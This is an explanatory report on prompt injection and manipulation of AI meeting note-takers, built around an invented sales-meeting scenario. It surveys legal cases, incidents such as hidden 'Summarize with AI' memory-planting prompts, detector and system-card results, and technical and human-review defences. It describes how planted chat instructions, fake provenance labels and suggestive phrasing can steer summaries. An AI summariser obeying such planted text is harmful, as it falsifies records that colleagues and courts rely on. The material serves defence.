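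Legal privilege protects some confidential material, such as communications with a lawyer to get legal advice, from discovery. Courts have only begun to apply such protections to AI, and the early rulings concern chatbots. Cahill's *A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings* describes three from early 2026. A federal court in New York refused to protect a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude, even though he later shared them with his lawyer. Federal courts in Michigan and Colorado protected AI material that people representing themselves had created for their own lawsuits.

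None of these rulings settles whether a company can withhold meeting notes. But Ana's meeting involved no lawyer and no expected lawsuit, so her company would have little basis for withholding the notes on these grounds.

Whether anyone can get the notes also depends on who has them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026) explains that courts will have to decide who possesses or controls AI notes before deciding who must produce them. If Ben brought his own note-taker, his firm or its software provider might hold a summary that Ana has never seen.

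### Whether a court would believe them

A company may have to hand over a summary that a court then gives little weight. Bloomberg Government reports that in *Dixon v. Royal Live Oaks Academy of the Arts* (2024), a federal court in South Carolina declined to consider automatically generated transcripts because they contained errors. The court ruled at summary judgment, when it can decide a case without a trial. The ruling suggests that Dev could challenge the notes, but he would need to show what was wrong with them.

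That gets harder with time. Cahill warns that people may struggle to find or correct transcription errors years later, when their memories have faded. Even if Dev proved that the line was false, he might not be able to prove that Ben caused it. The summariser could have treated a joke as a serious statement, for example. Skadden notes that transcripts don't accurately reflect the inflections that signal jokes or sarcasm.

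The New York City Bar Association said in a formal opinion of December 2025 that lawyers should check AI transcripts and summaries of client conversations before keeping them. According to National Law Review, it also recommends an agreement, when clients use their own AI tools, that the output is not binding until the law firm has reviewed it for accuracy. A company could make a similar agreement with a supplier, though a court might still want to see the unreviewed notes.

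Ben's chat message may be the best evidence of what happened. According to Koestel (2026), in *AI meeting transcripts pose new litigation discovery risks*, chat logs from meetings may be discoverable too. The log would show Ben's request under his name, just before the notes recorded a decision that nobody had made.

The company may have deleted the transcript and AI drafts before the dispute begins. Clifford Chance recommends deleting the underlying AI material once the board has approved its minutes, unless the company has a legal reason to keep it. This removes false drafts that could cause trouble later, but also the transcript that could show the approved minutes are wrong.

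Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must stop routine deletion of relevant material. Skadden describes a 2026 Delaware case in which the court quoted a chief executive's chatbot conversations as evidence of his motive for trying to avoid a possible $250 million payment. The court also noted that someone had deleted some of the logs.

### Documented events

Nobody seems to have published a confirmed case of someone deliberately manipulating an AI meeting summary. Such manipulation may be rare, but victims may also mistake it for ordinary error, and a company that discovers it has little reason to disclose it. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

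The closest case came before Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. *Aggressive behaviour, fake evidence* (Tse, 2026) reports that a window fabricator claimed unfair dismissal and submitted recordings and transcripts of the meeting at which his job ended. In February 2026, the commission found that he had changed them to suit his version of events, and gave them no weight. It relied partly on a letter, dated four days after the meeting, that described a mutual agreement to end his employment.

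Tse mentions no AI note-taker, and the worker altered the record after the meeting instead of influencing how software wrote it. But the case confirms that people do falsify meeting records when they have something to gain. It also shows the value of a separate document from around the same time. In the invented case, an email in which Ana told Ben that the team had postponed its choice could provide the same kind of evidence.

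In 2025, the commission also dealt with a dispute over automatic transcripts. An online psychology practice had dismissed a senior psychologist for alleged serious misconduct. Its staff often recorded conversations with transcription software such as Tactiq, and she argued that the records were incomplete or misrepresented events, according to FairWork Mate's summary (2025). The commission found the dismissal unfair and ordered compensation. The summary describes disagreements about how to interpret the transcripts but includes no finding that anyone tampered with them.

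The better-known incidents with note-takers are leaks. OECD's *AI Meeting Assistants Leak Confidential Business Conversations* (2024) records that Otter.ai and Zoom's AI Companion automatically sent private post-meeting discussions to the wrong people, and that a potential deal collapsed as a result. AI Incident Database's *Incident 811* describes the same kind of leak. Neither involves a false summary, but both show how quickly the software can distribute unchecked text.

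DTEX, a security company, investigated a finance employee who used a personal account to move sensitive data into a cloud-based AI tool. The misuse was deliberate, but again the employee took information and did not change a record.

The best evidence that ordinary businesses would try something like Ben's attack comes from web page summaries. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the user's own AI assistant with a prepared prompt, which asks for a summary of the page but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company in later conversations, after the user has forgotten clicking the button.

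Microsoft researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. All came from real businesses, including a security vendor, and some were written to store whole passages of advertising. Free tools for adding these buttons are marketed as a way to get more attention from AI systems.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft says the attempts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier results. To illustrate the possible harm, it describes a fictional finance chief who asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers and signs a contract worth millions because of a planted recommendation. It does not report a real purchase of this kind.

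Like Ben, the companies wanted software to recommend them without the reader knowing why. But they took less of a risk, because a misleading button on a website is easy to pass off as marketing, whereas Ben would be posting under his own name to people he hopes to sell to. Microsoft's figures therefore make attempts to manipulate meeting notes more plausible, but are weak evidence of how common such attempts are.

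### Demonstrations and predictions

Researchers carried out the attacks on ZoomMate, Google's calendar assistant and Copilot in Word as demonstrations. They show that such attacks can work on commercial products, but not that criminals or competitors have used them. PointGuard AI's *Gemini Prompt Injection Exposes Calendar Data* describes the calendar attack as a confirmed proof of concept with no documented widespread exploitation.

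Evron and Schneier's claim that people aim their remarks at the AI note-taker instead of trying to persuade their colleagues is still mainly a prediction, with little support beyond one executive's impression.

Lawyers and consultants also describe problems they have seen in private. In Angelo's article, the adviser Arielle Patrick says that clients have lost legal privilege because a note-taker sent confidential notes to a group that didn't include a lawyer. She also says that notes are sometimes inaccurate. She gives no names or figures and doesn't suggest that anyone caused the errors on purpose, though her clients might not have been able to tell if someone had.

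## Technical defences and what each one stops

A company can try to keep Ben's false lines out of its records at several points, from when he joins the call to when the notes are delivered. Most technical defences stop one kind of manipulation but miss another, and nearly all also exclude some honest content.

### Restricting who can add input

If the company turns off the chat input, as Stanford did for Zoom, Ben's chat message can't reach the automatic summary. This works however he words the message, because no model has to recognise it as an attack. Blocking guests from presenting or renaming themselves closes other routes in the same way.

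But people also use the chat to correct a figure, paste the exact name of a product or contribute without interrupting. A narrower setting would leave the chat open to everyone but send only employees' messages to the summariser. This would stop Ben from planting content through the chat, but Dev still could.

Restricting the summariser's inputs does little to stop planted content that is spoken aloud, because any guest who is allowed to speak can add words to the transcript. Guests' speech can't always be excluded, since notes of a sales meeting would be useless without what the supplier said.

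Cutting inputs can also make the notes less accurate, since one system in *OSynth* was much better at naming the right task owner when it had name lists, emails, slides and agendas. A company could probably keep some of that benefit by supplying material it wrote itself, such as a staff list, and leaving out emails and slides sent by outsiders.

### Labelling where each input came from

Provenance is the record of where each input came from, such as its speaker, chat author or file. Evron and Schneier suggest that meeting software tag each input with its provenance. Ben's message would then reach the model with a label such as "chat, Ben, guest, 14:58", and the model could treat it as a guest's claim about what the team decided. They also cite advice from the security company CloudSEK to show provenance to users. A manager who sees that a takeaway came only from a supplier's chat message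 has good reason to ask Ana about it.

Microsoft separates untrusted input from the rest of the prompt with a technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Labelling untrusted input this way helps, but the model can still ignore the labels. When Pandey and Bhujang put tags around untrusted data, attacks that imitated structure usually still worked on their summaries. An attacker can also type a fake label, so the software has to remove anything that looks like one from participants' text.

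Ordinary code can enforce a label more strictly. PYMNTS also describes FIDES, a Microsoft approach that protects agents with information flow control. Software of this kind generally tracks which data came from an untrusted source and blocks certain actions that this data could have influenced. The rule holds whatever the attacker writes, so it is a good safeguard for an agent about to send a contract. It suits a summary less well, because guests' words are supposed to influence the summary. Software that blocked everything they influenced would also leave out Ben's honest offer.

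Labels require little beyond some extra text in the prompt and the work of keeping them attached when the software edits or merges passages. They don't help when the label is wrong, such as when Ben speaks under Chloe's name, or when the source is a trusted employee who is lying.

### Filtering suspicious text

A detector is a separate program that reads text before the summariser does and estimates whether it contains a planted instruction. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) trained one on 20,000 examples and tested it on about 24,000 others. The planted text included plain requests, commands to ignore earlier instructions, and fake answers followed by a new task.

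They argue that a detector is useful only if it rarely raises false alarms, since nearly all the text it reads is harmless. So they measured how many attacks each detector caught at a fixed false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | Attacks caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 94.8% | 65.3% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 43.2% | 31.5% |
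| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 12.8% | 9.4% |

Suppose a company's meetings produce 10,000 chat messages a month and 10 contain planted instructions. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best detector would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 100 false alarms. At 0.1%, it would catch six or seven and raise about 10 false alarms. Someone could check about 17 flagged messages a month, but would probably stop reading carefully at 110.

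These figures are probably optimistic for meetings. Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the same data they used for the final test, which they acknowledge was a mistake, and they excluded automatically optimised attacks. Their harmless examples were chatbot requests and tasks such as coding problems. Meetings are full of ordinary instructions, which might cause far more false alarms. Detection rates can also fall sharply on different data. Meta had reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, but Jacob's team measured 12.8% on their own data.

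The setup that Jacob and colleagues describe entirely blocks any request that raises an alarm. If a note-taker did this, any guest could prevent the notes by posting an obvious command, so it makes more sense to flag or remove the suspicious line.

A detector of this kind would miss both Ben's careful remarks about the price and a plain false statement from Dev, because neither contains an instruction.

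### Looking inside the model

Other detectors examine the summarising model's internal calculations instead of the text alone. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five such methods on two open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each model, and many of the tasks asked for a summary. In one example, someone added a command to meeting notes telling the model to reveal its hidden instructions. The model refused and offered a summary instead.

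They separated attacks whose instructions the model followed from those it didn't. The table gives the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What it looks for | Qwen: failed attacks | Qwen: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
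| PIShield | Signs that the prompt contains an injection | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| J-Lens | Concepts related to an attack | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's instruction | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Role Confusion | Planted text that the model represents like a privileged instruction | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Exposure probe | Signs that the model has encountered an injection | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

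PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model can easily recognise and reject an obvious command, while a subtler one may influence the answer without leaving such a clear trace. A company that compared these detectors by overall score might choose one that is good at catching attacks that would have failed anyway.

Attention Tracker was best at finding successful attacks on both models, but this doesn't show that it would catch Ben's. The researchers tested only two fairly small models and one prompt format, with a clearly marked boundary around the untrusted text. They also deliberately strengthened some attacks and had to adapt the methods to make them comparable. These methods need access to the model's internals. A company has that access if it runs an open model itself, but not if it subscribes to Teams or Zoom.

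### Giving some remarks less weight

Speakers can phrase their remarks to influence the summariser without planting an instruction, so Evron and Schneier propose changing how much each remark counts. A summariser could give repeated content less weight, discount phrases such as "key takeaway", and weight people's words by their role or by how central they are to the discussion. Evron and Schneier report no test of these measures.

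The software could discount repetition by grouping remarks that make the same point and counting each group once. This would help against Ben, who says twice that the price fits the budget. But people also repeat themselves for good reasons. Chloe may have to mention the security test three times because the others keep talking over her, and Ana may restate her decision for someone who joined late.

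The software could remove cue phrases before the summariser reads the transcript, so that "The key point of our offer is the price" becomes "Our offer's price". This takes away Ben's advantage, but it also stops Ana from using the same phrases to protect her decision.

Evron and Schneier's list of techniques also includes short, clear statements. A summariser that discounted these would penalise anyone who speaks plainly, possibly including people who work in a second language and have learned to rely on standard phrases. Evron and Schneier worry that "the articulate are gaining an invisible advantage over the wise", but penalising clear speech wouldn't help wise people who speak clearly.

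Weighting speakers by role is riskier. Suppose Ana's words count three times, Dev's twice, Chloe's once and Ben's half. Ben's influence shrinks, but Dev's remark about the budget now outranks the warning from Chloe, the only person in the room who has tested the product. Junior staff often know most about a technical problem, and they may already find it hard to object. An objection that only one person raises is also unlikely to look central.

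A better defence would check what each person has the authority to decide. Ana can choose the supplier, Dev can confirm the budget, and Chloe can accept a task for herself. The summariser would therefore give no authority to Ben's claim about which supplier to use, regardless of his rank or how much he says. But someone has to enter these permissions and keep them current, and they fail if the speaker labels are wrong.

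Such weighting may not make the record more accurate if it blocks planted content but also drops a true warning. A company that tries it should test it on honest meetings as well as manipulated ones, and count how often it drops true points made by junior staff, guests and people who speak briefly.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Language model developers do this training, so the company that sells the note-taker has little to do except choose a resistant model and update it. Some developers publish test results in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks.

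In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark built by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, designed to make an AI agent do things such as steal data, destroy files or make payments. A single attempt had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0%, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. For most models from other companies, it was between 24% and 53%.

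Such a number also depends on the set of attacks. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the rate for Opus 5 over 15 attempts was 2.0% in July 2026. By September, the reported set had 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, and the rate had risen to 4.8%.

The rates can be much higher when the attacker trains on the test scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in three of Anthropic's tests, with the models reasoning before they answered. Each cell gives the rate without safeguards against injection, then the rate with them.

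| Setting | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, strongest attacker | 56.9%, then 12.8% | 90.9%, then 18.2% | 19.5%, then 15.8% |
| Controlling a computer's screen | 0.07%, then 0.07% | 0.18%, then 0.18% | 2.25%, then 1.46% |
| Browsing the web | 2.64%, then 0% | 2.09%, then 0% | 0.28%, then 0% |

Anthropic describes the coding test as highly permissive, because the attacker has practised on the same 40 scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Ben gets one attempt per meeting and can't see the prompt. But a supplier with weekly calls and access to the notes could slowly learn what works. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards reduced the hijack rate for an older model, Opus 4.8, from 31.5% to 0.5%.

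Some requests to Fable 5.1 trigger a safety filter that passes them to the older Opus 4.8. In the coding test, all the successful attacks came through these passed-on requests, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A company that buys an AI note-taker should therefore ask which models can write its notes, including any fallback.

OpenAI publishes less detail than Anthropic. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers injection in a single section, on known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services. The card gives a robustness score instead of an attack success rate, so the result can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. Upgrading to a newer model doesn't guarantee better resistance to injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards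 were worse at blocking injections than before, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation showed comparable regressions.

All these results concern agents that take harmful actions, so they are weak evidence about summaries. Part of Anthropic's browser protection blocks dangerous actions, but such a filter wouldn't recognise a false takeaway as one. Chang and colleagues' rewritten attacks, which changed only content, sometimes worked on a model that had resisted all the originals. A low attack success rate on a system card is a reason to prefer a model, but the company still needs to test the model with false decisions planted in its own meetings.

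A model that never obeyed a planted instruction would still have to decide which honest remarks matter. It might also become too strict and ignore Ana when she says "Put that in the minutes." Gupta and Tembey cite earlier work in which defences that did well on fixed tests rejected helpful instructions in more realistic settings.

### Limiting what the summary can contain

With fixed output fields, the model fills in a form instead of writing freely. The software might accept only an invited person as a task's owner, a valid date as its deadline and one of a few labels for each decision. The owner check would have prevented the OpenAI system in *OSynth* from giving Darren's task to a "Ryan" who wasn't in the meeting. Fixed fields also leave little room for a planted link or advertisement.

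Ben's false decision fits the form perfectly well, however, and fixed output only halved the success of false authority in Pandey and Bhujang's summaries.

A form whose only choices are "agreed" and "not agreed" also loses conditions such as "provided the test succeeds". A field for unfinished questions would record Ana's postponement separately, so Ben's remarks about the price would be less likely to displace it. The form should also allow "no owner", because the model may otherwise invent an owner to fill the field.

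### Comparing several summaries

A note-taker can summarise the same transcript several times and keep only what most of the summaries contain. Evron and Schneier mention a consensus approach of this kind. It removes many random errors, but not the effects of planted content that usually works.

If a false item appears in each summary with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that it appears in at least two of three summaries is:

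3*p*² − 2*p*³

In the invented test, the target item appeared in 15% of summaries without Ben's remarks and 70% with them. Keeping only items that appear in at least two of three summaries would lower the 15% to about 6% but raise the 70% to about 78%. The notes would therefore be more reliable when Ben behaved honestly but slightly less reliable when he didn't, and they would cost three times as much to write.

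Comparing summaries from different models helps if the models make different mistakes, but models from different companies have broadly similar priorities. It is more revealing to compare summaries that each leave out one participant's input. If the notes report that the supplier was signed off when Ben's chat message is included, but report a postponement when it is left out, the takeaway depends on Ben alone. The software should flag such a line rather than delete it, because leaving out Ana's legitimate announcement would also change the notes.

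### Rewarding people whose claims others support

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, developed a more elaborate comparison for AI search, where a model combines several web pages into one answer. It scores each source by whether others corroborate its claims:

1. To judge one source, a model drafts a summary from the other sources and splits it into separate claims. The source therefore can't choose the claims on which the method judges it.
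2. The model records whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
3. The method calculates how often two sources take the same stance on the same claim. It then subtracts how often they match when it compares their stances on two different claims, and averages the result over all the other sources.
4. It removes sources whose score is too low and writes the final summary from the rest.

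The subtraction removes the reward for easy agreement. A source that supports every claim matches another source as often on different claims as on the same one, so it scores about zero.

In a simple case where the quantities are the same for every claim, the expected score of source *i* against source *j* is:

2π(1 − π) × α*ᵢ*α*ⱼ* × η*ᵢ*η*ⱼ*

Here π is the share of claims that are true, and α is the share on which a source takes a stance. Informativeness, η, is the chance that a source supports a true claim minus the chance that it supports a false one. It is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong.

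The method worked well in its intended setting, where most sources were reliable, one presented a plausible falsehood and one contained a prompt injection. On one collection of questions, the share of correct answers rose from 25.1% with an ordinary summary to 72.3%. On another, it rose from 15.6% to 77.1%. Keeping only the claims that a majority of sources supported gave about 38% on both. The scoring cost about seven cents per question, which would be acceptable for a meeting.

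A meeting is a much less suitable setting, partly because the method can remove a dissenter who is right. In an extreme case, half the claims are true, everyone addresses all of them, and Ana, Dev and Ben are wrong about every one while Chloe is right. Ana, Dev and Ben each score +0.5 against one another and −0.5 against Chloe. Averaged over their three peers, they each score about +0.17, and Chloe scores −0.5. The threshold of 0.06 that Jiang and colleagues used would keep the three who are wrong and remove Chloe.

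It would make no difference whether the three had conspired or made an honest mistake. This is consistent with the researchers' proof, which assumes that a source's peers are informative on average and so gives no protection when most people in the room are wrong, which is when a dissenter matters most.

They did test one kind of collusion, adding four sources that contradicted every claim. Simple majority scoring ranked an adversarial source above the truthful ones, while their method gave the four sources scores near zero. But Ben and Dev, who would have no reason to contradict everything, would agree on one useful falsehood and tell the truth about the rest.

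That strategy hardly affects their scores. If someone reverses a fraction *f* of their stances at random, their informativeness falls to 1 − 2*f* times its honest value, so one lie among 20 claims lowers Ben's score by about 10%. The researchers used a fixed threshold in their experiments. For that rule, they prove that honesty is strictly better than misreporting only when a source misreports a substantial share of its claims, and Ben needs to misreport just one. They also describe a rule in which a source's chance of inclusion rises steadily with its score. Under that rule, a single lie would lower Ben's chance of inclusion, but only slightly.

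Several other assumptions fail in meetings. Web pages have separate authors, but people in a meeting hear one another and may repeat what Ana says because she is in charge. The method also assumes that a source is silent on a claim because it doesn't cover that topic, but a junior employee may stay silent to avoid trouble. Accurate colleagues can also score too low because most things people say in a project meeting are true. If 95% of claims are true and each person addresses half of them, even perfectly accurate colleagues have an expected score of only 0.024, which is below the threshold.

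Even when the scores are right, the method removes everything a low-scoring source said. If Chloe fell below the threshold, it would remove her promise to finish the test along with her objection. Her promise needs no corroboration, because only she can make it.

Corroboration could still help with the narrow question of what Ana announced. Everyone heard her, so a takeaway that only Ben supports is suspect. The software could flag it for Ana without ranking or removing participants.

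### Requiring evidence for each item

The last technical defence links each line of the notes to the transcript passage that supports it, so a reader can go straight to that passage instead of searching an hour of talk. The language model chooses the passage, and ordinary code can check that the quotation appears there. This stops invented quotations, but a real quotation can still mislead by leaving out the condition that came just after it.

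A company could turn these links into a rule, for example that an action item enters the record only with a quoted passage, the speaker's name and the owner's own words accepting the task. The table applies this rule to four items from the different versions of Ana's meeting.

| Proposed action item | Quoted passage and speaker | Owner's acceptance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe will finish the security test by 14 March | "I can finish the security test by 14 March", Chloe | Same passage | Enters the record |
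| Dev will send Ben's firm a contract by Friday | At best, Ben's chat message | None | Stays out |
| Ben will send Dev the contract terms | "I'll send Dev our contract terms", Ben | Same passage | Enters the record |
| Chloe will finish the security test in May | "I'll need until May", Ben under Chloe's name | Same passage, wrongly labelled | Enters the record |

The rule stops Ben's false task because he can't accept it for Dev. But Ben could describe the contract and then immediately ask Dev an easy question, hoping the model will attach Dev's "Sure" to the wrong request. The acceptance should therefore name the task or directly answer a request that does. A wrong speaker label also defeats the rule, as the last row shows, so the software should leave uncertain labels for someone to confirm.

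The rule doesn't cover the false takeaway that the team chose Ben's firm, since a takeaway has no owner. A similar rule could allow the software to record a decision only if the person entitled to make it has stated it. Ana never said she had chosen Ben's firm, so the software would leave the takeaway out of the summary, provided the company has configured it to treat the choice as hers.

Some genuine tasks will fail the test. Dev may nod when Ana asks him to book a room, or she may give a task to someone who isn't there. The software can list these as "unconfirmed" and ask the proposed owner to confirm them, which adds a message and a short delay. The company also has to keep the transcript, at least until people have checked the notes.

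The rule can't detect omissions, because it only checks items that appear in the summary. If the summariser drops Chloe's test, every remaining item may still be fully supported by evidence. A search of the transcript for missing promises would probably find "I can finish the security test by 14 March", but it would also find trivial ones like "I'll get some coffee". It could miss Ana's postponement, which isn't a promise.

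A shift of emphasis is even harder to stop. Each line that Ben got into the notes through careful phrasing is supported by a real passage, and both owners accepted their tasks. The software would approve every line, and a manager who followed every link could still believe that the team had nearly chosen Ben's firm.

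## Human review of generated minutes

Chloe could catch what that software misses because she heard Ana postpone the decision. In human review, a person checks the generated summary before it counts as the record. Review works only if the reviewer knows what happened in the meeting and still remembers it after reading the notes.

### What a reviewer has to catch

A false item is the easiest error to see because it appears in the minutes. When Dev reads that he has to send Ben's firm a contract, he can ask who agreed to that.

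When the minutes assign a task to the wrong person, that person is more likely to notice the mistake than the task's real owner. If the minutes give Chloe's security test to Dev, he will probably object, but Chloe may search the emailed minutes for her own name, find nothing and close them.

Shifted emphasis is harder to spot because every sentence is true. The reviewer has to judge whether notes that open with the price and mention the test last would mislead someone who missed the meeting.

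Omissions are the hardest errors to spot when the reviewer reads only the summary. The summary doesn't mention Ana's postponement, so even a careful reviewer will miss the omission unless they remember the postponement unprompted.

Omissions are also common. In *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something*, Dave Saunders describes a study in which annotators compared AI summaries with the transcripts of 35 real meetings. They found that 97% of one older model's summaries lacked information they thought should be included. Current models probably do better. The study had a separate category for missing decisions and actions, which are what Ben wants to remove.

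People often don't check AI output at all. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Saunders also describes, people reported scrutinising it about 59% of the time. A common reason for not checking was that the task seemed too trivial, and the researchers gave a summary of meeting minutes as an example. Only 23 of the 319 had ever checked a source that the tool cited. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be lower.

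AI note-takers may also leave fewer people able to review the notes. In a randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 7,137 workers, those with the tool were more likely to join meetings over five minutes late and to leave over ten minutes early. Anyone who left before Ana announced the postponement can't notice that it is missing from the notes.

### Reading a false summary of something you saw

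Reading a false account can impair people's memory of events they had already learned about accurately. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details impaired people's memory of the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

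Some reviewers of meeting notes may approve a false line because they have forgotten the detail and rely on the summary. Others may remember the detail but approve the line anyway because they think the summary is more likely to be right.

The experiment doesn't show how often employees would accept a false decision, because the participants had only read about the incident. Chloe promised to do the security test herself and would probably remember that better than a detail in a stranger's case.

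PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes another experiment, in which people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than others, but the difference could have been chance. A chatbot that slipped false details into a conversation had a larger effect. The experiment tested people's memory immediately, so one possible explanation is that a misleading summary distorts memory more once it has started to fade. If so, a company should review its notes on the day of the meeting.

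Labelling the notes as AI-written is unlikely to solve the problem. MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie*, an opinion column about research with the memory psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, reports that AI-generated material can alter people's memories even when they know AI generated it. Chloe would learn from the label that the notes could contain an error, but not that Ana's decision is missing.

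Asking people to look for errors seems to work better. Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report, and watching police body-camera footage. Their article describes these as largely effective, but their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial. A reviewer should therefore actively look for errors in the notes before approving them, but may still miss some.

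### A review procedure

These findings suggest a review in six steps:

1. Before closing the meeting, the chair states the decisions, open questions and tasks aloud.
2. One person writes them down before reading the generated summary.
3. That person compares the note with the summary.
4. Someone checks any disagreement against the recording.
5. Each owner accepts their task.
6. A named person with no stake in the outcome approves the notes.

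Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on real meetings, so the case for it rests on the reasons for each step.

Stating the decisions aloud, as OldScribe did with the faculty minutes, lets people object while everyone is still present. The chair should also say what the group has *not* decided, since open questions are easily left out of a summary. A general "Any objections?" tends to produce silence, so Ana should ask Chloe and Dev by name whether the list is right. She can also say that the list is final unless she confirms a change, which removes the advantage of posting a chat message in the last seconds of the call.

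The note has to come before the summary because people tend to hold on to whichever account they see first. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this with 278 online shoppers. Each shopper rated four products at three points: after reading the seller's description, after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or a few of the reviews themselves, and after reading the other. The researchers had altered real summaries so that some praised a product and others criticised the same features.

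The summary influenced people more when they read it before the reviews. The published coefficients imply that it moved their attitude to the product about 0.9 points in its own direction on a five-point scale when it came first, and about 0.4 points when it came after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either order.

People also underestimated the summary's effect on them. It had more influence than the reviews in about 27% to 28% of cases, but participants ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%. A reviewer who feels unaffected by the generated notes may therefore be wrong. The study measured opinions about products such as cameras and dog leashes, not memories of a meeting, and the altered summaries were more one-sided than real ones usually are. But even this indirect evidence is a good reason to write a note first, since doing so takes little effort.

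The note can be three or four lines long. Someone who attended the whole meeting should write it during the chair's closing statement, because the automatic summary may arrive within seconds. The company should also turn off automatic emailing until someone has approved the summary. Otherwise the other people who could check it will have read the false version first.

Human note-takers can be biased too, but the chair's spoken list limits how much they can distort the record, because the other attendees have just heard what the note should contain.

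The reviewer has to compare the note and the summary in both directions. Checking that each line of the note appears in the summary finds omissions, and checking that each line of the summary appears in the note finds additions. To check the emphasis, the reviewer can show the summary to a colleague who missed the meeting and ask what the team decided. If the colleague answers "They're going with Ben's firm, subject to a test", the summary needs rewriting even if every sentence in it is true.

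When the note and the summary disagree, either may be wrong, so someone has to check the recording or, for a chat message, the chat log. The transcript is not enough to check what was said, because it may contain the same misheard date or wrong speaker label as the summary.

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, show how much it can matter whether people look at the original. They gave 917 people questions about short videos. Some also had an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant gave correct answers in the first two rounds, then mostly plausible but false ones in the third.

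In that third round, people with the assistant who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video got only about 20% of the answers right, around 30 percentage points worse than people who hadn't watched it and had no assistant. Those who had watched it did only 5 to 9 points worse than similar viewers without an assistant. People chose whether to watch, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they were.

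Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful, deceptive or absent. So if Dev's manager says she is sure the notes are right, her confidence is little evidence that they are. The result also suggests that a run of accurate summaries may not prepare people for a false one.

Each owner has to accept their task because the notes can't create an obligation for someone who never agreed to it. If the task was planted, "Please confirm that you will send the contract by Friday" repeats the false claim, so it is better to ask "What did you agree to do, and by when?"

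There is evidence that leading questions can create false memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent video of a robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of which contained false details. One of these questions mentioned the place where the robbers left their car, although they had arrived on foot.

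People who answered these questions in a plain survey had false memories on 21.6% of the five points, compared with 10.8% for people who skipped them. For people questioned by a chatbot that praised and elaborated on their answers, the figure was 36.4%, and it was almost the same a week later. A company that uses an assistant to collect confirmations should therefore make sure it asks people open questions and doesn't praise their answers.

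Somebody has to be responsible for approving the minutes. Evron and Schneier point out that participants may want the record to present their own view as authoritative, so the approver shouldn't be someone who gains from a particular version. The approver needn't have attended the meeting, but has to see the note and the disputed items as well as the finished minutes. If everyone at a small company has a stake, two people who want different outcomes can approve the minutes together.

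Naming an approver may also make people more likely to carry out the earlier steps. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports research finding that service workers fail to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody is paying attention to the errors.

### The procedure in Ben's meeting

Before closing the call, Ana says, "We have postponed choosing a supplier until Chloe finishes the security test, which she'll do by 14 March. There are no other tasks." Chloe and Dev both agree. Chloe writes:

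> Supplier not chosen. Waiting for the security test.
>
> Chloe: security test by 14 March.
>
> No other tasks.

She then opens the generated notes. Ella, who runs another department and won't use the product, is the approver. The table shows what happens with the different false notes Ben's meeting might produce.

| Problem in the generated notes | What differs from Chloe's note | How the team resolves it |
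|---|---|---|
| Ben's careful phrasing has displaced the postponement | The decision is missing, and Ben has a task to send contract terms | The recording contains Ana's closing statement. Dev says he didn't ask for the terms |
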